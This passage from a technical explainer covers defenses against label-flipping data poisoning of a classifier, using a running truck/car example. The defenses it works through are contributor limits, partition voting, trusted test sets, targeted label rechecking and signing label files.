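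The developer also has to choose K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards or weakens more correct pairs than necessary.

### Limiting contributors

A developer can also reduce the number of false labels that reach training. After the attacks on Gmail's spam filter, one recommendation was to limit how much a small group of users can contribute. For a rare class, the limit has to apply to the class as well as to the whole dataset. In the running example, a limit of 100 labels per person, or 1% of the data, would still let one person relabel 98 of the 200 rare examples. With a limit of two rare examples per person, the same attack would take 49 accounts.

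Such a limit is hard to enforce because nobody knows for certain which items are rare until someone has labelled them. The developer can make a first guess from features learned without labels. The limit also works only if creating new accounts is hard or expensive.

Partition voting can also limit each contributor's influence. If the developer puts all of one person's labels in the same part, that person can change only one vote, however many labels they falsify. The earlier certificate of 55 flips then covers 55 dishonest contributors. This would not suit a project where a few people supply most of the rare labels, because those labels would end up in only a few parts.

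### Keeping a trusted test set

Jagielski and colleagues suggest a varied, carefully annotated test set as a way around their theorem, because it adds human knowledge that the training data lack. Such a set can reveal attacks only on groups it includes, so 100 trucks recorded in dry weather would not reveal an attack on trucks in rain.

Some of the trusted examples can also help repair the model, as long as the developer tests it on different ones. If half of a group's training labels are "truck" and half are "car", a handful of trusted labels can show which is right. The developer has to give the trusted labels extra weight, because otherwise an attacker could outnumber them by flipping a few more labels.

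### Checking the rare labels

Careful rechecking takes much less time when it covers only the rare class. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking the 200 rare labels in the running example takes 1 hour and 40 minutes, while checking all 10,000 labels takes about 83 hours.

The quicker check, which covers only examples labelled "rare", finds common examples relabelled as rare but misses rare examples relabelled as common. If the attacker has relabelled 98 common examples as rare, the developer can find all 98 by checking 298 labels, which takes about two and a half hours. If the attacker has relabelled 98 rare examples as common, the developer checks the remaining 102 rare labels in 51 minutes and finds no errors, because all 98 false labels are among the 9,898 examples labelled "common".

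A random check of the common labels can reveal such an attack without finding most of its flips. Checking 300 of these labels takes two and a half hours and has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 98 flips, with three found on average. If the errors are all trucks labelled as cars, the developer has a reason to look further, though a few errors could be honest mistakes.

The next step could be to check the examples labeled as the common class that most resemble known members of the rare class, again using features learned without labels. This should find many randomly flipped trucks quickly. But if every truck recorded in rain is labeled "car", the correctly labeled trucks may not resemble those trucks closely enough for the search to find them. Including trusted examples of trucks in rain would help.

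The developer should sign or hash the label file only after these checks, because a signature or hash can reveal later changes to the labels but not labels that were already wrong. Recording in the same file who supplied each label lets the developer recheck all of a contributor's labels if some prove false.
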